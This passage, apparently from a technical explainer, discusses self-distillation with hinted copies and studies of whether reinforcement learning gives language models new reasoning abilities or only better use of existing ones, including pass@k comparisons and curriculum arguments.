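The student can learn from the hinted copy only what it could have worked out from the prompt. Suppose the student gives a useful algebraic step a probability of 0.2, while the copy, which is given the solution, gives it 0.9. The reason the step is useful can be worked out from the problem, so the student can learn to take it in similar problems. Now suppose the next step is a choice among four options that look equally good without the hint. The copy puts all its probability on one option each time, but over many problems the student can do no better than give each option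 a probability of 0.25. Gao's argument about imitation applies here too, with the hint as the missing fact.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of the method, cites experiments in which hints lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by up to a relative 17% but helped ordinary instruction-tuned models. The review attributes the harm to the kind of hint rather than to self-distillation itself. It describes partial hints as safer, such as error messages or a record of a stronger model's actions without its reasoning. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses another safeguard, a cap on how much each token can contribute to the loss.

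### New abilities or better use of old ones

A model can score higher after training because it can solve new kinds of problems, or because it more often finds solutions it already wrote occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these explanations by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning with answer keys or software tests. They measured pass@$k$, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

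The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them on maths, coding and visual problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved in 256 attempts fell.

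Training can raise a model's score with one attempt while lowering its score with many. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its average score is 5% with one attempt, but with 256 attempts it almost certainly solves both. If training raises its success rate to 60% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, its average score with one attempt rises to 30%, but it can't score above 50% however many attempts it makes.

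Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores when there are so many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had written at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, and the trained model had for 23. In coding, chance is an unlikely explanation, since a program has to pass all its tests. Sampling the trained models at a higher temperature narrowed the difference in scores but didn't remove it.

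Other self-training experiments had similar results. Song and colleagues found that repeated self-improvement raised pass@$k$ for small $k$ and lowered it for large $k$, perhaps because the model rejected correct answers that were rare. In the MBPP experiment by Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, five rounds of training on correct solutions raised the success rate on the training problems from 22.7% to 62.6% with one attempt, but the rate with 32 attempts fell slightly, from 69.8% to 69.0%. Adding weak data on the failed problems raised the 32-attempt rate to 84.0%, so focusing on problems the model couldn't solve did increase the number it could solve, at least among the training problems.

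Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning doesn't create new ways of reasoning, while distillation can. Their distilled model, a 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. The comparison somewhat favors distillation, because the student also learned from a very large set of worked solutions.

The evidence does not fully support the broader conclusion. Yue and colleagues compared 16 responses from each model on only two problems to show that the trained model's solutions were already likely under the base model. They used publicly available models from 2025 or earlier, and one of the coding models had trained for only 832 steps, whereas DeepSeek ran its 32B experiment for more than 10,000. They leave open whether much larger training runs would surpass the base model, and suggest better exploration and tasks with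 several rounds of interaction as ways to surpass it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that a curriculum, meaning a planned order of training problems, can take a model beyond its base.

A model could plausibly learn to solve long problems by training on its own correct answers to short ones. Suppose a problem needs 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so training on that problem alone would almost never produce a correct response to learn from. But the model solves two-step problems a quarter of the time. If practice on short problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, and the skill carries over, it will solve the 20-step problem 36% of the time. The base model could already get each step right some of the time, but in 1,000 attempts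 it would have had only about a 0.1% chance of solving the problem.
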